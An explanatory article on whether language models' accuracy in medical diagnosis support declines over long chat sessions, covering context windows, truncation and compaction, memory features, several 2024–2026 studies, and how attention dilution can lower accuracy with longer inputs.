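# Declining accuracy of language models over long sessions in medical diagnosis support

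## What is a session, and what builds up in it?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It produces a reply piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything in its input and the part of the reply it has already produced. Doctors and patients use such models for diagnosis support, in which the model suggests or ranks possible diagnoses and a person makes the decision. A typical request contains a short description of the patient (age, complaint, examination findings, laboratory results) and a question, such as which diagnosis is most likely.

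Researchers usually test a model's diagnostic accuracy one case at a time. In practice, someone may type case after case into the same chat all morning, and accuracy on the fortieth patient may differ from the published figure. There is little direct medical evidence on this, and the results are mixed. Weighing that evidence requires knowing what a chat program does between messages, which differs from what users might assume from the screen.

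### How a chat works

A language model keeps no running memory between turns, and answering a case doesn't change its internal parameters. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless" in its developer guide. The model appears to remember earlier messages because the software around it stores them and sends them again with every new one.

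Providers measure this traffic in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their software to Claude models, shows a request containing only "Hello, Claude" that comes to 12 input tokens. The next example asks for a description of language models and comes to 30, including the greeting and the reply to it, which are sent along as history. The programmer may even write the earlier replies by hand, because the model receives them simply as more input. A wrong diagnosis in the third reply likewise goes back into the model with the fourth message and every later one until somebody removes it.

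Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message. The model still has to process just as much text, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in the chain as input at each turn.

A session is one continuous conversation in which the software resends the earlier messages and replies, called the conversation history, to the model at each turn. A fresh session has no earlier cases in it, and a session reset starts a fresh session.

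The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for its newer models and 200,000 for the others. Instructions, images, documents and the reply the model is writing all count toward the limit. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, well before the window is full.

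If a case description takes 400 tokens and an answer takes 300, each finished case adds 700 tokens to the session. By the hundredth case, the session already holds 99 × 700 = 69,300 tokens about other patients. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* puts 200,000 tokens at about 500 pages, so this material would fill about 170 pages. The 400 tokens about the current patient are 0.6% of the input.

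This estimate is too low for many current models. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the history by default on its recent models. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per case, the history would hold about 168,000 tokens before the hundredth patient.

### Three ways to present a hundred cases

A tester or clinic can give a model 100 cases in three ways. In a single-prompt batch, all the cases go into one message and the model answers them in one output. The cases can also go into one session one at a time, with the model answering each before the next arrives. Or each case can have its own new session. The table uses the same assumed lengths as before and leaves out standing instructions.

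| Format | Input when the model answers case 1 | Input when the model answers case 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt batch | All 100 cases, no answers (40,000 tokens) | All 100 cases and the model's own 99 answers (69,700 tokens) |
| One after another in one session | Case 1 only (400 tokens) | 99 earlier cases with their answers, then case 100 (69,700 tokens) |
| Fresh session for each case | Case 1 only (400 tokens) | Case 100 only (400 tokens) |

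By the last case, the batch and the session contain the same amount of text in a different order. They differ most at the first case, when the model's input contains all 100 patients in a batch but only one in a session. The session's input then grows with each case. A session also lets the user correct or praise answers between cases, and those remarks stay in the history. A batch can exceed a model's output limit, because the model must write all 30,000 tokens of answers in one response. One version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, could write at most 16,384.

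A poor result on a batch test does not establish that accuracy falls over a session, because a batch has no easier early stage to compare the result with.

### When the conversation gets too long

The hundred cases fit easily into a window of a million tokens, but some products have much smaller windows. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed windows for the fast "Instant" version of the model of 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on the Plus and Business plans and 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise. (OpenAI's *Pricing* gave 27,000 for the free plan in the same month, so these numbers are best treated as approximate.) At 700 tokens per case, a 32,000-token window is full after about 45 patients. In practice it fills sooner, because system instructions, stored memories and the model's internal processing also take up space.

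What happens next depends on the software. A program that sends too long an input directly to a Claude model gets an error message. Some chat products truncate the conversation by dropping the oldest messages, which Anthropic describes for chat interfaces as "first in, first out". Google's *Manage application history* recommends that developers estimate the token count before each request and, if it is too high, keep fewer past messages or shorten the summary that replaces them. Other chat products end the conversation. In *Can't read past chat anymore*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one participant says it is expected behaviour that a ChatGPT conversation reaches a maximum length and cannot continue.

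With truncation, the amount of text from other patients stops growing once the window is full. If the software keeps the last 45 cases, the same amount of earlier text precedes patient 100 and patient 300, so any effect of length alone should have leveled off by then.

Summarising is now the main method at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which call it compaction. On paid plans with code execution switched on, the Claude app summarises earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, and Anthropic expects this to let most conversations continue indefinitely. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a chat tool for members of the American university that sends the model a summary along with the latest messages word for word. A second compaction builds on the first summary, so an error in the first can pass into the next. Dartmouth's tool can grey out the messages that the summary has replaced.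 Without a sign like this, a user who scrolls up sees the full text of a case, though the model may now have only a line or two about it.

In OpenAI's service for developers, compaction produces an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward in fewer tokens and is not meant for people to read. A clinician therefore cannot check what it retains about the morning's patients, or whether a finding from one has been attached to another. The risk of such mix-ups is inferred from how summaries work, not measured. The providers clearly designed these functions around a single continuing task, which is different from a session covering forty unrelated patients. OpenAI's code examples are a long programming job and a trip to Kyoto, and Dartmouth's summaries preserve decisions, preferences and "where the task stands".

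### Memory between chats

A new chat is a fresh session only if nothing carries over from earlier ones, and ChatGPT and Claude both now have memory features that can carry information over. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It selects what is relevant to a reply and does not keep every detail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar system, which saves individual topics during a chat and makes them available in the next. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old conversations.

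Memory defaults differ by type of account and are more protective for institutions, so a clinician with a personal account is probably the most exposed. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI leaves its newer "improved memory" off unless an administrator allows it. OpenAI says its agreement with customers on protected health information does not cover the feature, and that nobody should enter patient data when using it. Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. On Claude's individual plans, memory is on by default. It does not save sensitive topics such as health unless the user opts in, but Anthropic's rule refers to the user's own health, so it is not entirely clear how it applies to patients a doctor describes.

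Private modes also differ. According to Anthropic, an incognito chat in Claude neither uses existing memory nor adds to it. A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't add to memory, but it can still draw on existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anyone who wants a strictly fresh session, for a test or for a patient, has to check this setting.

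All of this describes what the products can do. How much a remembered fragment of one patient's case changes another patient's diagnosis has to be measured separately.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Most published figures for diagnostic accuracy come from case-based question sets, where each item has a short patient description, a question and a reference answer. The best known is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference.

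In *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination*, El Natour, Abou Alfa and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots 119 sample questions from the first part of the American medical licensing examination. They opened a new chat after each question to avoid carry-over from the previous one. Of the questions, 78 presented a clinical scenario to analyze and 41 asked for facts. The best chatbot, Grok 2, answered 109 of the 119 correctly (91.6%), including 70 of the 78 clinical scenarios (89.7%).

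A score like this has three limits. The model picks from a list of options that includes the right answer, and real patients don't come with such a list. The test is also small. With 119 questions, the margin of error around 91.6% is about five percentage points, so a decline of three or four points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Finally, the score covers only the first answer in an empty chat, and even two short follow-ups can change accuracy. When El Natour and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" twice on every question, Microsoft Copilot's accuracy rose from 84.9% on the first attempt to 89.9% on the third.

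Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, make the more basic objection that examination questions misrepresent clinical reasoning, in which information arrives in stages and the doctor has to make decisions under uncertainty along the way. They took 29 cases from a medical manual and led 21 models through each one, from the list of possible diagnoses through tests and final diagnosis to treatment. Each request to a model included the full conversation so far. Nearly every model did best on the final diagnosis. The early list of possible diagnoses was the weakest part, with failure rates often above 80% under a rule that gave full credit only for answers with all the correct options and no wrong ones.

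Each case in Rao and colleagues' test is a long conversation about one patient, which is different from a session that covers many patients. The model needs the history in their test, because without the examination findings from an earlier turn it would have little to base a final diagnosis on. In a session with a hundred unrelated patients, almost everything in the history is irrelevant to the current question, and the ideal model would ignore it. The better results late in each of their cases don't show that long histories are harmless, because the later questions come with more findings and involve an easier task.

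El Natour and colleagues started a new chat for every question, and Rao and colleagues ran every case separately, so both studies measured how a model performs on the first patient of a session.

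## How far does accuracy fall when many medical cases share one session?

Most of the direct evidence on accuracy for later patients in a session comes from two 2026 studies, which found drops of very different sizes. Chatbots that answered 331 dental examination questions in one conversation did somewhat worse on the later questions, but those questions also covered harder topics. In a test of small clinical tasks such as dose calculations, accuracy fell from 73% with five tasks in a batch to 17% with eighty. A smaller 2024 study of spine MRI reports found a steep fall in some chatbots and none in another. None of the three studies measured diagnosis over a long run of unrelated patients, which is what a doctor's session would contain.

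### A dental examination in one conversation

The American Academy of Periodontology sets a yearly examination for dentists who are training as gum specialists. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, gave the 331 multiple-choice questions of the 2024 edition to GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the ordinary paid chat apps. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 in two formats. In the "Full Test" format, they sent the whole examination in a single prompt. In the "Individual Question" format, they sent one question per message and waited for each answer. They tested Claude only in the individual format.

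Overall scores ranged from 78% for GPT-4 on the full test to 87% for Claude. Dhaimade and Henderson fitted a logistic regression to the GPT-5 and Claude runs to estimate how the odds of a correct answer changed with each further question. The estimated odds fell by about 0.3% per question for GPT-5 on the full test (odds ratio 0.997, p = 0.035) and by about 0.5% for Claude with individual questions (odds ratio 0.995, p = 0.011). The fall of about 0.2% for GPT-5 with individual questions was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.998, p = 0.223).

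Ratios this close to 1 can still produce a large drop in accuracy over a whole examination. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so an accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A ratio of 0.997 multiplies the odds by 0.997 at every question. Over the 330 questions after the first, that gives odds of 9 × 0.997³³⁰ = 9 × 0.371 = 3.34, or an accuracy of 3.34 / 4.34 = 77%. The paper describes the ratio as a 0.3% decrease in the odds per question, which is easy to misread as a loss of 0.3 percentage points of accuracy per question. That would take 90% below zero before the end of the exam.

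The table applies the three ratios, and the ends of their confidence intervals, to the same assumed starting accuracy of 90%.

| Run | Odds ratio per question (95% interval) | Accuracy at question 331 | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full test | 0.997 (0.993–1.000) | 77% | 47–90% |
| GPT-5, individual questions | 0.998 (0.995–1.001) | 82% | 63–93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, individual questions | 0.995 (0.992–0.999) | 63% | 39–87% |

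The ranges are very wide. Rounding alone moves the result from 74% to 80%, because a published 0.997 could be anything between 0.9965 and 0.9975.

The 90% starting accuracy is also only a convenient assumption. Claude averaged 86.7% over the whole examination, and a curve with that average and a ratio of 0.995 starts near 94% and ends near 76%. For GPT-5, which averaged about 80% on the full test, the matching curve falls from about 87% to 71%. These losses are large, if real, but most of the loss comes from the number of questions. Over forty questions, a ratio of 0.997 lowers accuracy from 90% to 89%, and a ratio of 0.995 lowers it to 88%, a drop that a doctor asking forty such questions in a morning would not notice.

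GPT-5's decline was significant in only one of the two formats, but the ratios are 0.997 and 0.998 and their intervals overlap almost completely. These results therefore don't show that asking one question at a time protected GPT-5.

### Harder topics came later

Dhaimade and Henderson kept the examination's questions in a fixed order, grouped by topic. The sections probably ran in the order the paper lists them. If so, the models answered questions on anatomy, biochemistry and microbiology first, and the diagnosis questions began at question 159. The next table gives the combined section scores for four stretches of the examination.

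| Questions | Topics | GPT-4, full test | GPT-4, individual | GPT-5, full test | GPT-5, individual | Claude, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–85 | Anatomy and statistics, biochemistry, microbiology | 93% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| 86–158 | Causes of gum disease, drugs | 82% | 84% | 75% | 84% | 95% |
| 159–291 | Diagnosis, treatment planning, therapy | 63% | 82% | 73% | 76% | 77% |
| 292–331 | Oral pathology and medicine | 85% | 58% | 73% | 93% | 88% |

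Every model did best on the opening questions, which test basic science, and worse on the later ones about diagnosis and treatment. This order of topics could produce the whole published trend. If every question is given the average score of its section, which removes any change within sections, the fitted curves have odds ratios of about 0.996, 0.998 and 0.996 for the three runs, close to the published 0.997, 0.998 and 0.995. Position could still have an effect, because a section's average would include any loss from coming late. The questions came in only one order, so these scores can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of position.

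A rough check suggests that accuracy did not fall steadily over the session. If it had, scores should have been lowest on the last forty questions, which covered oral pathology. GPT-5 got 93% of these right when given them one at a time, and Claude got 88%. On the diagnosis section, more than a hundred questions earlier, they scored only 66% and 62%.

Topic cannot fully explain the last row, however. GPT-5 answered eight fewer of the same forty questions correctly on the full test than with individual questions, which would fit a loss of accuracy near the end of a very long output. But GPT-4 got 34 right on the full test and only 23 with individual questions. Its run with individual questions has the steepest fall in the table, from 95% to 58%, but the published position analysis covers only GPT-5 and Claude. With only forty questions and two models moving in opposite directions, I think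 the most likely explanation is chance or some quirk of the individual runs.

The raw answers accompany the paper, so a regression with topic as an added factor would be easy to run.

A test can avoid this problem by keeping the difficulty constant. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this in a non-medical task of 100 turns, and accuracy still fell sharply.

The examination is also a poor test of diagnosis support. Dhaimade and Henderson counted 186 questions of general fact, 126 about particular researchers or studies, ten with images, and only nine clinical scenarios that required reasoning in several steps. Even an unambiguous decline in accuracy would therefore mostly reflect poorer recall of facts.

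The chat app may also have limited how much of the session GPT-5 could see. GPT-5 had to give a confidence rating and a citation with each answer. If each question and its reply came to 200 tokens, the individual run built up a history of about 66,000 tokens, roughly twice the 32,000-token window that OpenAI listed for one of its later models on the Plus plan. If GPT-5 had a similar window, truncation may have kept the history it could see from growing in the second half of the run.

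### One question at a time against all at once

Both GPT models scored higher when given questions individually than when given the full test. GPT-4 scored 82.8% against 78.1% (p = 0.14), and GPT-5 scored 84.3% against 80.9% (p = 0.31). Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the 4.1-point difference with the two models pooled (p = 0.065).

With only 331 questions, the non-significant result is compatible with a wide range of true differences. GPT-5 answered 38 questions correctly only when they were asked individually and 27 only when they were part of the full test. From these counts, the true difference could be between about one percentage point in favour of the full test and eight in favour of individual questions. The paper also gives two scores for GPT-5 on the full test, 266 of 329 in the text and 259 of 331 in the breakdown by section. With the lower score, the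 gap grows to six points and is borderline significant.

Even a larger gap would not show what a session reset can achieve, because the study did not test questions in fresh sessions. In the individual format, question 300 was asked in the same conversation as the 299 questions before it. Dhaimade and Henderson acknowledge this and recommend that future studies compare isolated sessions with continuous ones. They also note that earlier questions may have helped with later ones, since language models can pick up patterns from examples in their input.

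*Benchmark evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of headache management, also tested models with questions asked in sequence and with questions asked all at once. ChatGPT-4o had significantly higher diagnostic accuracy than Grok-3 when the questions came in sequence, but no models differed significantly when the questions came all at once. These comparisons are between models within each format, so they don't show whether either format lowered accuracy overall.

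In the periodontology study, the format affected the confidence ratings and citations more than the answers themselves. When questions were asked individually, GPT-5's stated confidence helped predict whether it was right, and each extra point was associated with 12.7% higher odds of a correct answer. On the full test, the increase was 1.3% and not significant. Dhaimade and Henderson also classed 51.5% of GPT-5's citations on the full test as hallucinated, meaning invented or badly wrong, compared with 32.0% for individual questions. (The paper attributes the 32.0% to GPT-4, but only GPT-5 and Claude had to supply citations.) Someone who submits a large batch and double-checks only the low-confidence answers would probably miss many of the errors.

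### Eighty clinical tasks at once

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, come closer to comparing shared and fresh sessions. They gave language models batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 clinical tasks. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could call tools such as a search function or a calculator over several steps. In the single-agent setup, one agent received the entire batch. In the multi-agent setup, a program called an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker, which saw only that task and had only one tool.

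In each task, an agent had to find a research abstract in an index of about 235,000 cancer papers, extract a field from a hospital discharge note, or calculate a drug dose from details such as the patient's weight. Klang and colleagues ran ten separate batches of each size for every model and setup. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitalization and spaces.

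When a single agent handled all the tasks, accuracy pooled over four models fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with eighty. With a separate worker for each task, it fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The difference between the setups was significant for every batch size above ten tasks.

The pooled figures mix very different models. With two of them, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, several large single-agent batches failed and returned no usable answer file, which is a different failure from a wrong answer about a patient. GPT-4.1-mini gives the clearest comparison. With five tasks, the single agent and the separate workers both scored 96%. With eighty, the single agent scored 33.9% and the separate workers 91.4%.

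That result is the best evidence so far that crowding many medical tasks together can severely reduce accuracy. Its important weakness as a test of isolation is that each worker had only one tool, while the single agent had to choose among all of them, so the setups differed in more than the amount of other material in view. In the pooled results, the workers were already 17.5 points ahead with only five tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini, the workers had no such early lead, so crowding is the more likely cause of the later steep drop in its accuracy.

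### Why the separate workers also lost accuracy

Pooled accuracy in the multi-agent setup still fell by 25 points, although batch size should not affect a worker that sees only one task. The loss was concentrated in the weaker models. GPT-4.1-mini lost less than five points, while average accuracy for the other three models fell from about 89% to about 57%, assuming the pooled figure weights all four models equally.

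Klang and colleagues attribute this to model size. They suggest that GPT-4.1-mini probably has the most parameters of the four, but that is a guess, and size alone doesn't explain why a worker with one task should do worse when there are 79 other workers. The orchestrator is a more direct explanation, because it still has to read the whole list, pass on each task correctly, choose the right tool and put eighty answers back in order. A weak model could make mistakes at any of these steps, and a correct answer attached to the wrong task would count as an error. The study gives no separate error rate for the orchestrator, so this is an inference. If it is right, giving every patient a fresh session would not help much when the orchestrator is overloaded.

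### How much the tasks resemble diagnosis

None of the tasks involves making a diagnosis, and Klang and colleagues say they did not set out to test clinical reasoning. A dose calculation has one correct number, but a diagnosis often has a ranked list of reasonable answers, and a slightly worse list can still contain the right disease. Exact matching is therefore likely to show a steeper fall in accuracy than a clinician's judgement of the same output would.

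The extraction task and diagnosis support share the risk of mixing up patients. An agent with eighty jobs in its context can take a date or a laboratory value from the wrong patient's note, and a chatbot could make the same mistake with a finding from an earlier case. The study's results don't show how often this happened.

GPT-4.1-mini's single agent processed 3.9 million tokens for eighty tasks, while the separate workers processed 60,000. The 3.9 million figure counts the history again every time the software resends it. By the same count, an ordinary chat with eighty cases would process about 2.3 million tokens, at the 700 tokens per case assumed earlier. A busy session could therefore come fairly close to the single agent's total, although the doctor's chat would begin with one case and the agent had all eighty from the start.

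### Spine reports in early 2024

Doctors had noticed a decline within single conversations before either of these studies. In *Programming Chatbots Using Natural Language* (Javan, Kim and colleagues, 2024), chatbots wrote the "impression" of neck MRI reports, the short conclusion that follows the detailed findings. The researchers gave each chatbot a set of rules and ten worked examples with corrections, then fed it new reports one after another. All the reports were mock-ups. One neuroradiologist scored each impression from one to five for diagnostic accuracy, style and redundancy.

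ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored poorly from the start. GPT-4 and Google's Bard scored well at first, but their scores dropped after about six or seven cases. The table shows mean scores for the first five cases and the next fifteen, as percentages of the maximum. The lowest possible score is one out of five, or 20%.

| Run | Diagnostic accuracy | Style | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 76% → 33% | 68% → 29% | 64% → 29% |
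| GPT-4, first set | 92% → 97% | 76% → 33% | 56% → 40% |
| GPT-4, second set, before reminder | 100% → 55% | 92% → 36% | 96% → 36% |
| GPT-4, second set, after reminder | 100% → 79% | 96% → 43% | 96% → 47% |

In GPT-4's first set, diagnostic accuracy rose slightly, a null result, but the model stopped writing in the style the radiologists had asked for. In the second set of the same study, diagnostic accuracy fell as well, by 45 points and later by 21.

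Midway through the second set, Javan and colleagues repeated the original rules and one example, and the scores went straight back up. This suggests that the decline came more from the early instructions losing their influence, or dropping out of the chatbot's context window, than from the model confusing patients. Claude 2, which accepted much longer inputs at the time, showed no decline over forty cases without a reminder and averaged 97% for diagnostic accuracy.

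The study had no significance tests, and the split after five cases was arbitrary. Most of the diagnostic work was also already complete in the findings section of each report. The chatbots are now several generations out of date, and the researchers expected a repeat to give different and perhaps better results. The study is mainly useful as an early example of how quickly chatbots can stop following instructions, and of how much of an apparent loss of accuracy can come from answers in the wrong format.

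### A fall that comes from the scoring

Some results look like a decline over a series of questions even though the model's accuracy never changes. Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) provide an unusually clear example in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*. They tested four models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing examination, each with two to four questions about the same patient, for 473 questions in total. They scored each model by the share of questions it answered correctly and by the share of cases in which it answered every question correctly.

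The share of cases in which a model answers every question correctly has to be lower than its accuracy on single questions. A model that is right 90% of the time gets two questions in a row right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, three in 73% and four in 66%. Cha and colleagues used this multiplication to predict each model's share, assuming that an error on one question makes an error on the next no more likely.

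| Model | Questions correct | Cases with every answer correct | Predicted from the question scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The prediction is close for every model and slightly too pessimistic for three of the four. Cha and colleagues sent each question in its own conversation, with no history from earlier questions, so a session effect was impossible. The gap between the two scores still grew with the number of questions in a case, which on a chart looks just like a model getting worse as the case goes on. For GPT-4o, the gap was 10.9 points in cases with two questions, 23.5 with three and 57.1 with four, although only seven cases had four questions.

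The study also found a smaller gap for larger versions of Qwen2.5. Multiplication accounts for this too, so the smaller gap need not mean that they are more consistent. The smallest version answered 74.4% of questions correctly. With the study's mix of two-, three- and four-question cases, that rate predicts that it would answer every question correctly in 48.4% of cases, and it did so in 48.1%. Cha and colleagues caution that the gap describes only the effect of combining questions into cases and does not directly measure consistency.

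If a model diagnoses each case with a constant accuracy of 90%, the chance of forty correct answers in a row is about 1.5%. A doctor would therefore find a mistake in nearly every session of that length even if the model never got worse. Accuracy is declining only if mistakes become more frequent toward the end of a session.

### Follow-up questions about one patient

A real decline can also have little to do with accumulated cases. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi (2026) collected 2,437 conversations from a Reddit forum where patients ask physicians questions, and had five models answer the patients' successive questions. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled by the third question. GPT-5's score fell by 16.2 points from 75.2 out of 100, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25.0 from 72.3. Weaker models stayed level or improved slightly.

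As in Rao and colleagues' test, the history concerns the same patient and is needed to answer the later questions. But the later questions here may be harder, because patients who ask a follow-up question often want to know about an exception or something the first answer left unclear. Three turns are also far too few to fill a context window, so the amount of text is unlikely to be what lowers accuracy.

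Errors also clustered in these conversations. After one wrong answer, another was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. In the Chinese examination, where every question had its own conversation, errors on the same case were close to independent. The shared conversation may have caused the clustering, but the two studies also used different questions and mostly different models. In addition, a model would make several errors about a difficult patient even if it answered each question separately.

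### Studies that don't report a reset

Published evaluations could supply more evidence, since many researchers have put dozens of medical questions to the same chatbot, but their papers often don't report whether the questions shared a chat. *Large language model use in clinical oncology* (Carl, Schramm and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies published up to March 2024 and found that they reported least well how the researchers had asked their questions. In nine studies, the researchers opened a new chat for each prompt. In one, they deliberately kept all the questions in a single conversation to reduce variability. By the review's counts, the other 24 reported neither practice.

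Even the count of nine may be too high, because it includes a study of 100 radiation oncology questions by Holmes and colleagues, praised in the review as the only one that fully describes its procedure. According to the review's summary, they sent the questions in batches of twenty and opened a new chat for each round of testing, so most questions followed others in the same chat. Carl and colleagues note that the extra context may have raised the score.

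The review covers one specialty and roughly the first year after ChatGPT's release, and reporting may have improved since. The median study used 51 questions. Its published accuracy is an average over a 51-question session if the researchers typed every question into one chat, or the accuracy with no earlier questions in the chat if they opened a new one each time. Differences in method between studies could hide a decline or create the appearance of one. The review found wide variation in accuracy and could not attribute it to any single cause.

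Some researchers design their tests to avoid a decline that they have not measured. In *Performance of large language models on veterinary undergraduate multiple-choice examinations*, Alonso Sousa, Bukhari and colleagues (2025) gave nine chatbots 250 questions, each built around a clinical scenario, in batches of five. They did this to prevent "potential chatbot overload or context loss", but did not test other batch sizes for comparison. They created a new account for each chatbot, but do not make clear whether they then entered all fifty batches in one chat. ChatGPT 4.5's score of 90.8% could therefore come from separate chats of five questions or from a single chat of 250.

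## Why can a longer input lower accuracy?

Every finished case makes the next request longer. The added text can mislead a model, for example when a later answer repeats an earlier wrong diagnosis. But some models also lose accuracy when the added text is blank, so length alone can lower accuracy. The likely causes are how a model divides its attention among the tokens of its input and how it keeps track of their positions.

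### How attention works

Attention is the part of a language model that controls how much each token in the input affects the token the model is writing. Suppose a message about a weak, dizzy patient includes a dangerously high potassium value, and the model is about to name a diagnosis. It goes through four steps:

1. It computes a list of numbers, the query, for the current position, and two more lists, a key and a value, for every token so far. Loosely speaking, the query describes what information would help at this point, a key describes what its token offers, and a value holds the information itself.
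2. It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the list's length. The result is the token's score.
3. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum goes on to the next stage of the model.

For a query q and keys k₁ to kₙ, each of length d, the score of token j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d, and its weight is

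wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token slightly reduces the weight of the others. If the potassium value is a single token with a score of 8, and N other tokens each have a score of 0, its weight is e⁸ / (e⁸ + N), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

| Other tokens (N) | Weight of the potassium value | Score it would need for a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
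| 400 | 0.88 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 70,000 | 0.04 | 12.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

The hundred-case session described earlier contains about 70,000 tokens. At that length, the potassium value has almost no influence on the weighted sum, even though its score has not changed. Researchers call this attention dilution, or dispersion. A model could prevent it, but the relevant token's score would have to exceed the others by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the input length, as the last column shows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this for the general case.

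### Why real models do better than the example

The table illustrates the problem but doesn't prove that real models have it. A model runs this calculation in many parallel "heads" and repeats it over dozens of layers. One head may spread its weight over the whole input while another concentrates on laboratory values. Training can also teach a head to give relevant tokens a very large lead, and the lead in the table has to grow by only about four points to offset an input seventy times longer.

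The example also assumes that only one token scores higher than the rest. If all 400 tokens of the current case scored 8 and the 69,300 tokens about other patients scored 0, the current case would still receive about 95% of the weight. Dilution is therefore a bigger risk for a single finding that scores only slightly higher than the other tokens than for the case as a whole.

Measurements show that models can give little attention to useful text. *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context in a multi-turn sample of 4,096 tokens. An experimental training method raised this share to 41.4%. Much of the remaining weight in such models goes to the first few tokens, which act as "attention sinks" that absorb weight when nothing else is strongly relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at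 Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink that takes half the weight does more harm in an input of a million tokens than in one of four thousand, because the useful tokens share the remaining half with many more other tokens.

Some newer designs limit dilution. In top-k attention, the model keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, which caps how far the weights can spread at any input length, according to *DashAttention* (2026). *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failures in searching very large document collections to dispersion. It studies a method that multiplies all scores by the logarithm of the input size, so that a relevant token's lead grows at the rate the table requires. It also studies having the later layers process only a shortlist of 256 documents. The companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about their attention designs,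 so nobody can use the table to predict how one of these products will handle a hundred cases.

### Position in the text

Attention by itself ignores word order, so models need a position encoding to mark where each token is. Many models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the attention score between two tokens also reflects the distance between them. Most training texts are short, so a model is trained on far more pairs of tokens a few hundred places apart than 60,000 places apart. It may therefore handle long distances worse, even when they fit in the context window.

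Developers can also extend a model's context window after training by rescaling the position encoding. The Qwen models that the software company Chroma tested, for example, have a window of 32,768 tokens, which a rescaling method extends to 131,072. A model with a larger advertised window may therefore have had little training on inputs of that length.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known position effect, in which models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at its beginning or end. *FocuSFT* describes the same U-shaped pattern in attention, with more weight on both ends whether or not the text there is relevant. But in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, the position of a hidden sentence made no notable difference in a simple search task.

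The current case always comes last in a session, where models tend to use information well, so a chatbot is unlikely to overlook it in the way that "lost in the middle" suggests. It is much more likely to overlook a correction that the doctor made at case 50 of 100.

### Padding a problem with irrelevant text

Researchers measure the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to a problem while keeping the problem itself the same. Levy and colleagues did this with short reasoning problems in 2024 and found that accuracy fell long before the input reached the maximum length the models could accept. The result did not show whether the models had trouble finding the relevant sentences or using them.

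In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer input lowers accuracy even when a model can retrieve the text it needs. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question exactly. At the full length, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, yet its accuracy was 24.2 points lower than without padding.

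The essays used as padding in that run might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In the two open models, they also masked the padding so that the models could not attend to it. The table shows the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, including medicine. MMLU is the closest of their four tasks to a medical examination.

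| Model | Padding | Accuracy with none | Change at 7,500 tokens | Change at 15,000 | Change at 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | 62.8% | −15.9 points | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | 53.8% | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o | Blank spaces | 82.4% | −2.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
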